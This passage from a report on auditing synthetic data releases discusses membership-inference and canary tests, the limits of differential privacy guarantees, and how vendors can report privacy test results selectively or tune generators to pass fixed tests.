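The provider should not release the file. Adding a little more noise to each flow might not help, because the attack combines thousands of flows from one household. The university wants to know how packets fill a shared link and doesn't need to know which flows came from the same home. The provider can therefore remove the grouping, limit how many flows each household contributes to training and try again with a fresh random split.

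This time the attacker first has to regroup the flows by their timing and behaviour. The attack flags 24 training households and 21 held-back ones, a gap of 0.15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.65. The upper end of that range is 0.8 points, so the file passes. The provider can release it but should also report the first failure, because testing twice gives a release two chances to pass by luck.

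### Formal guarantees and attack tests

Haney and colleagues recommend using both formal guarantees, which put an upper bound on the risk, and attacks, which put a lower bound on it when they succeed. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about the risk.

Attacks can reveal that a guarantee is false. Suppose a vendor claims $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 0$. Each canary has a 50% chance of being in the training data, so an attacker can be right about it at most

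$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{e}{1+e} \approx 73\%$$

of the time. If the auditor guesses about 100 canaries and gets 90 right, the claim is almost certainly wrong. The cause might be a software bug or, as in the hospital records that Stadler and colleagues tested, a step that reads the raw data before the private algorithm begins. If the auditor gets 55 right, the guarantee may hold, but the result doesn't prove it.

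A differential privacy guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no suite can test, but it may be too loose to be useful. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that $\varepsilon$ is usually between 1 and 20 in practice, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ the earlier inequality ruled out nothing at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They nevertheless conclude that differential privacy, properly applied, can reduce all three legal risks to an acceptable level. But the panel considered $\varepsilon$ an adequate measure only when close to zero, and wanted the same attack tests for every release, with or without a guarantee.

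The panel's advice is the safer rule at the values of $\varepsilon$ that organisations usually choose. If $\varepsilon$ is small for each person, an auditor can reasonably skip the shadow models, which take a lot of compute, and use canaries to check the software. The property test is still necessary because the guarantee doesn't protect facts about the whole dataset.

### Whether more tests invite selective reporting

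A vendor that runs many privacy tests can publish only the favorable results, and Pilgram and colleagues cite a survey that describes more than 80 privacy metrics. Longer suites also make false alarms more likely, even for an honest auditor. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Combining all the results into one score further understates the risk. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025, all from the vendor Gretel) describes a procedure that simulates many membership attacks, averages the results and converts the average into a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". If nine attacks are right 50% of the time and one is right 90% of the time, the average is 54%, but a real attacker would use the one that is right 90% of the time.

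Owners can limit selective reporting by publishing the tests and pass marks before they see any results, then reporting every result. The worst result, corrected for the number of tests, should decide whether the release passes. If a result on one set of records looks suspicious, the auditor should test again on records they haven't used, which will usually expose a false alarm.

Developers can tune a generator to pass a fixed list of tests. Some vendors already delete synthetic records that are too close to real ones, which directly improves the distance scores. Haney and colleagues also expect a skilled person attacking a particular generator by hand to do better than any automatic suite. Auditors should therefore be free to add attacks after studying the generator. If an added attack succeeds, and also works on unused records, the owner should withhold the release. An added attack that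 fails shouldn't make up for the generator failing a test on the published list.
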